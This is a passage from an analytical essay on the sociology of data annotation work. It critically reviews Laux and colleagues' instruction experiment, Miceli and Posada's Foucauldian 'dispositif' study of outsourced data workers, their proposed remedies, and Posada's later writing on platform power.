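More detailed instructions would fill some of these gaps. In *Better pay, clearer guidance*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2025) argued that AI companies have an economic interest in providing them because better instructions lead to more accurate labels. They drew on their own experiment, published as *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2024). They recruited 307 people in Europe and North America through an online platform and asked them to sort 100 photos of building entrances by whether they were barrier-free for wheelchair users.

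Participants received one of three instructions at random. The "standard" required only that a wheelchair user be able to get in without another person's help. The "rules" prohibited steps at the entrance, allowed a doorstep of up to two centimetres and required a handrail on any ramp. The "incomplete rules" left out the two-centimetre limit and the handrail.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Photos that caused trouble | Said the instruction "helped a lot" |
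|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 85.6% | 14 | 56% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | 16 | 40% |
| Standard | 74.9% | 18 | 43% |

Clear rules raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points over the standard, and workers found them more helpful. But one of the researchers had made the answer key by applying the full rules, so "accuracy" means agreement with those rules. A worker following the standard could reasonably label a gentle ramp "barrier-free" if a wheelchair user could easily manage it alone, but the key would count that answer as wrong if the ramp had no handrail, which the standard never mentioned. Consistent with this, the gap was largest on entrances that the key classed as not barrier-free, where accuracy was 76% under the rules and 60% under the standard.

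Laux and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that people with the full rules still made mistakes, so the task was not mere copying. They add that different personal views of accessibility are undesirable in this field, and that the rules came from German building codes, which apply where most of the entrances stand. The building codes are the best defence, because they give the answer key a basis outside the experiment. It is still unclear how much of the gap comes from careless judgement and how much from criteria that only one group had seen. Judgements by wheelchair users would have been a useful second answer key.

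The experiment supports one part of Miceli and Posada's argument, since a more detailed instruction brought people's labels closer to its author's answers. It also shows that this can happen without poverty or threats. The researchers offered half of the participants a £3 bonus, on top of £4.50, if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers matched the key. The bonus only raised average accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, and its effect was statistically significant only among people who had the full rules. This suggests that pressure has little effect when workers cannot see the standard they have to meet, although a small bonus in a five-minute study is very different from the loss of someone's only income.

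Gonzalo had to guess what his client would count as hateful. Clearer rules would probably have spared him some rejected work. They would also have raised his accuracy score, even though they would have left him less room to apply his own understanding of what insults Latinos.

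## From the workshop paper to the "data-production dispositif"

In 2021, Miceli and Posada could already describe what instructions contained and how managers and software enforced them, but they had no single framework for studying both together. They found one in the work of Michel Foucault, who used the French word *dispositif* for a network of discourses, practices and objects that together steer what people do and take for granted. In their 2022 study, they give prisons, the police and academia as examples. A prison combines laws and expert reports about criminals, routines such as roll calls, and walls and cells. A report that calls a prisoner dangerous justifies keeping him in a cell, which in turn makes the report seem correct.

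### Foucault's idea and a method for using it

In Foucault's theory, power works through relations between people and is owned by nobody. It works best when people regard those relations as inevitable. A dispositif responds to what he called an "urgent need" of a particular time and place. The German scholar Jürgen Link pointed out that *disposition* in everyday French can mean being at someone's disposal, so researchers can ask who is at whose disposal.

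This theory fits awkwardly with the claim that clients "impose" categories. If power flows through everyone who uses a category, it affects the clients too. An earlier draft by Miceli and Posada addressed this with a distinction from the discourse researchers Siegfried Jäger and Florentine Maier. The power *of* discourses lies in the limits they set on what anyone regards as normal. Power *over* discourses is some people's better chance of changing those limits, whether or not they mean to manipulate anyone. An American engineer who lists six races is repeating a convention that others invented but, unlike an annotator in Caracas, can change the list. The published paper omits this distinction, although its argument depends on it.

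Foucault never set out a method for studying dispositifs. Jäger and Maier proposed one, which they describe as flexible, and Miceli and Posada adapted it to data work.

| Part of the method | Main material | What the researchers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| What people say and write | 210 instruction documents | Assumptions in labels, definitions, examples and warnings |
| What people do | 55 interviews | How workers interpret instructions, deal with managers and depend on the pay |
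| What people build into objects | Observation at the firm and on the platforms | How screens, scores and records limit workers' choices |

The 2021 findings mostly went into the analysis of what people say and write. Miceli and Posada coded the whole collection of documents for recurring themes, read selected fragments closely, and compared them with the interviews and observations. They also examined the documents as objects, for example as barriers to workers who read little English. Contracts, privacy policies and non-disclosure agreements were also in English, and workers usually signed them without understanding the full terms.

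### What changed in a year

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Workshop abstract | 37-page journal article |
| Interviews | 27 | 55 |
| Instruction documents | 210 | 210 |
| Subject | Labelling images | Four kinds of data work |
| Method | Critical discourse analysis and interviews | Dispositif analysis, which includes discourse analysis |
| Clients' instructions in print | Two quoted warnings | Eight extracts |

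Most of the new evidence concerns practices and objects. The workshop paper mentioned interfaces and algorithms only briefly. The longer study added workers' accounts of pay, bans and training, and the researchers' observations of the software.

The 55 interviews were with 41 data workers, six managers and eight people on the client side. The list of interviewees in the paper, however, contains 43 workers, ten at the Argentine firm and 33 on the platforms. Two people worked for both Tasksource and Workerhub, so they apparently appear twice. The earlier draft supports this explanation, because Miceli and Posada counted 31 platform workers there. (Its introduction gives 50 interviews with workers, which must be a mistake, since the 14 managers and clients would bring the total to 64.)

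Not all of the interviews were new. Those at the Argentine firm took place before the pandemic, and a reviewer called Elisabeth appears in both those interviews and the 2020 study. Both papers also draw on interviews with managers from Iraq, Kenya and India. Miceli and Posada write that their findings agree with the earlier study, but some of that agreement probably comes from using the same interviews.

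Miceli and Posada took their four kinds of task from a classification by Paola Tubaro, Antonio Casilli and Marion Coville. Besides annotating data, workers generate it, check the output of algorithms and impersonate an AI. One generation task offered $2.50 for a photograph of a worker's glasses prescription. In a checking task, workers compared two lists of up to eight search suggestions and chose the better one. At the Argentine firm, workers reviewed posts that a client's algorithm had flagged on its online marketplaces, using handbooks with the rules of each marketplace. Several described the violent language and disturbing images as "tough".

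Impersonation tasks take the control of workers furthest. A social media company had Clickrating workers chat with users, drawing on prepared "facts, history, and characteristics". A worker who had no answer was to apologise and offer a related fact instead. The client was scripting workers' conversations, which is much more control than limiting the labels they can use, but the researchers found only one such task. At the other extreme, Clickrating workers looked up the addresses and telephone numbers of companies in the United States, and it is hard to see how that task imposes a worldview. The wider scope gives a fuller picture of data work, but the argument about worldviews does not apply equally to all of it.

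### How the parts are supposed to fit together

Miceli and Posada argue that the documents, the workers' dependence and the software support one another. The documents define the right answers in advance. Workers who need the money accept those answers, and the software's menus and scores make it hard to give others. "Without any of these elements", they write, the dispositif could not function. It responds to an urgent need, the AI industry's demand for more and cheaper data, and its goal is to produce compliant workers who know little about the rest of the production chain.

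The claim that every element is necessary is too strong if "function" means that people follow instructions. The participants in the European and North American experiment on wheelchair access followed detailed rules without being poor or under threat. Dependence may still be necessary to get people to follow instructions for about $20 a week, with no right to complain. The interviews support this narrower claim much better.

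It is also unclear who has the "goal" of producing compliant workers. Competition could produce them without anyone intending it, if platforms recruit where people accept low pay and clients choose the cheapest supplier that delivers usable data. The study contains parts of such an explanation, such as the firm's policy of turning down candidates with better prospects. But Miceli and Posada do not follow a client through the choice of a supplier, where the pressure for cheap data would be easiest to see.

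### Bias or power?

Miceli, Posada and Tianling Yang made the general case for this kind of research in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2022). "Studying up" is the anthropologist Laura Nader's expression for studying the people who hold power instead of only those who live under it. Miceli, Posada and Yang argued that researchers often speak of bias when they should speak of power. The word "bias" suggests a fault in a dataset or an annotator that someone can measure and remove. They also wanted researchers to ask about working conditions, commercial pressure and the social setting in which people produce data.

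This change of focus makes sense because measuring bias requires a correct answer for comparison, and in data work the client often supplies it. A measurement of annotators' bias can therefore have the same flaw as an accuracy score. But measurements of bias can reveal harm that an account of power would miss. A developer who compares a face recognition system's errors across groups can learn which groups it fails, even without knowing who ordered the labels. Research on power can then help explain how the errors arose.

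The dispositif study only partly meets this standard. It analyses many client documents, but only eight of its 55 interviews were with people on the client side. These eight came from four companies, and half of them worked for the same company in Germany. Miceli and Posada don't report that any of them wrote an instruction in the collection, so the study doesn't include the writers' own explanations of its most striking extracts.

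### What would count against the framework?

If an annotator finds the client's categories obvious, Miceli and Posada would attribute this to a discourse that both sides share. If the annotator finds the categories absurd but applies them anyway, they attribute this to a different discourse, that the client is always right. They also count workers' own networks and guides among the practices of the dispositif, and they write that people never cease to act within dispositifs. It is therefore hard to imagine any worker behaviour that would count against the framework.

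Miceli and Posada defend their use of the dispositif as "methodological, rather than theoretical". It is useful as a method because it helped them notice the English contracts and the minimum payout, which someone who studied only the wording of instructions would have missed. But they also make causal claims, for example that the dispositif has "a crucial effect" on the outputs of models. That claim would be doubtful if well-paid annotators who were free to add labels produced nearly the same dataset as the platform workers, or if models trained on the two datasets behaved alike. Miceli and Posada did not measure finished datasets or models, so their study cannot establish whether the claim is true.

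Ordinary contracts and management explain much of what the researchers saw. A client who cannot watch the work writes a specification, checks samples and refuses to pay for faulty goods. This accounts for most of the scores, reviews and records of changes. Some limits in the software may exist simply because a tool was unfinished. Jeff, who managed an outsourcing firm in Iraq, complained that an open-source tool had no feature for creating predefined attributes, which made the work harder. In a commercial tool that the researchers examined, however, the project owner could let workers add labels, so keeping the list closed was somebody's decision.

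Management alone is a weaker explanation for why platform workers could not report a bad category, because a client should want to hear about one before paying for thousands of useless labels. Perhaps reading the complaints would cost more than it saved. Or perhaps nobody on the client's side imagined that a worker in Venezuela might know better, which is the sort of assumption that dispositif analysis is meant to uncover. More interviews with clients could help distinguish these explanations.

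The basic insight doesn't depend on Foucault, since Miceli and colleagues had reached much of it in 2020 using Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, in *Position*, likewise argue that arrangements of people and technologies construct every ground truth. The dispositif mainly adds a reason to study contracts, screens and pay alongside the labels.

### The limits that the authors accept

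Miceli and Posada write that their findings apply to the places and people they studied, and that their own position influenced what they saw. Both grew up in working-class families in the same regions as the workers but worked at institutions in the Global North. They aimed for "inter-subject comprehensibility" instead of objectivity, meaning that an interpretation should be plausible to both of them and fit the setting. This standard is normal in interpretive research, but it is a fairly weak check when both researchers are trained in sociology and use the same theory. They also compared several kinds of evidence, however, and discussed their interpretations with managers and clients.

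Miceli and Posada also accept that their analysis is incomplete. They argue that no dispositif works in isolation and that a single paper could not cover the connections with science, the economy and the technology industry, which they see as an opportunity for later research. That is reasonable, but postponing the connections with the technology industry is awkward because the study is about that industry's worldview.

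### Three remedies and the case for paying for them

Miceli and Posada call for dismantling the dispositif, although they expect another to take its place. Their practical proposals are more modest, and for each one they ask why a client would want it.

Miceli and Posada want clients to show workers the whole production chain. Instructions would explain what system the data is for, where people will use it and why the task matters, and workers would receive technical and language training. The commercial argument is that informed workers do better work. Workers at the Argentine firm said that knowing more about clients and their products would help them perform better, and Miceli and Posada found them more engaged than workers on Tasksource and Workerhub. The argument is plausible, but nobody tested it. The proposal also conflicts with clients' wish for secrecy, which had kept managers from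 explaining the project on fake identity documents.

Miceli and Posada also want companies to treat data workers as assets and improve their conditions. All the client-side interviewees had used both platforms and outsourcing firms, and they attributed the firms' better data to stable teams and direct contact with project managers. Some preferred to keep the work in-house when it required a "feel for the data". Miceli and Posada suggest that better conditions might cost less than removing bias from a finished dataset, but they give no figures. The comparison between platforms and firms is also better evidence for stable jobs and direct contact than for higher wages, because the Argentine firm paid only the legal minimum.

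Finally, Miceli and Posada propose that clients let workers and affected people question the instructions. Clients could then save on rewrites and avoid public scandals. In a plain-language summary of the study, Miceli and Posada write that companies that accepted feedback could find and correct errors faster, but the paper itself doesn't measure this. Workers and affected people are often different groups. A Venezuelan annotator may notice a missing insult against Latinos but has no special knowledge of caste in India or of sleeping rough in Chicago. Asking annotators is a good start, but it doesn't replace asking the people in the pictures.

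The commercial arguments are in tension with the diagnosis. If the industry's demand for cheap data produces obedient workers, either clients misunderstand their interests or obedience saves them money. Where it saves money, a promise of better data may not persuade them, and change would have to come from workers' organisations or the law.

### Writing down disagreements

Miceli developed the idea of feedback further in her dissertation, *Whose Truth?* (2022), on outsourcing firms in Argentina and Bulgaria. She argued that clients can impose their preferred "truth values" on data as long as they can pay workers to apply them. She worked with employees of both firms over a long period to design better ways of documenting data production. The records were meant to preserve moments of dissent and give workers a way to influence the instructions.

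For the rule about people sitting on the ground, such a record could state who asked about the category, what the client replied, when the label changed and how many images the team had already labelled under the old rule. A developer could then check whether the dataset mixes two meanings of "pedestrian". The Argentine firm already recorded clients' changes. Miceli's proposal would add the workers' objections, including those the client rejected.

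The Lamarr Institute's *Data Annotation for Computer Vision* supports such records because nobody can understand the assumptions in a dataset if the context of annotation stays hidden. But documentation cannot force a client to change anything. It also won't capture much dissent if workers expect to lose their jobs for expressing it, so it probably depends on the better working conditions that Miceli also demands.

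### Posada's later work

In a chapter of *Decoding Digital Authoritarianism* (2023), a report for Canada's foreign ministry, Posada introduced the term "epistemic authoritarianism". "Digital authoritarianism" usually refers to governments using technology to watch and repress their populations. Posada applied the idea to platforms that rely on exploited workers, especially in Africa and Latin America, to establish what counts as ground truth.

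This moves the emphasis from the client who writes the instructions to the platform that administers them. The change makes sense where the platform sets the test or treats the most common answer as correct, but less so where the client supplied the taxonomy. The comparison with a dictatorship is apt in that workers have no vote and often no appeal, but a platform has to keep its clients satisfied because they can take their business elsewhere.

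Posada was also one of eight authors of *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on ground truth that selected 346 papers for analysis from 30,897 at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. The review describes "performative alignment", in which the threat of non-payment makes workers hide their own view and guess what the client wants. This closely matches what Gonzalo said about hate speech. But it is not broad independent confirmation, because the review cites only three papers for the point and Posada had already helped to develop the argument.

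In their review, Munir and colleagues also propose that annotators help write the guidelines and record their judgement calls in a log of updates. They want workers to be able to refuse a project without getting a lower rating or losing future work. They also point to a newer way of steering annotators, in which a model suggests a label and a person only checks it. People are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree, so the suggestion can guide them even where the written instruction leaves the question open.

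The review also cites research on toxic comments in which changing the make-up of a hypothetical jury of annotators altered 14% of the classifications. This limits the argument about instructions, because who labels the data can matter as well as who writes the rules. The review covers only leading English-language conferences and acknowledges that this leaves out much of the work by local communities and practitioners.

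Posada's book *Platform Extractivism*, published in October 2026, returns to three platforms in Venezuela and to a theme of his earlier work. In *The Coloniality of Data Work in Latin America*, Posada (2021) combined interviews and platform documents with web traffic data for 93 platforms, and argued that data work continues a centuries-old division of labour, with clients in rich economies and workers in the Global South. The publisher describes the new book as an account of how platforms profit from economic instability and extract value from vulnerable people, and does not mention annotation instructions. The book will therefore probably contribute to the argument about instructions mainly by explaining more fully why workers have so little room to refuse them.
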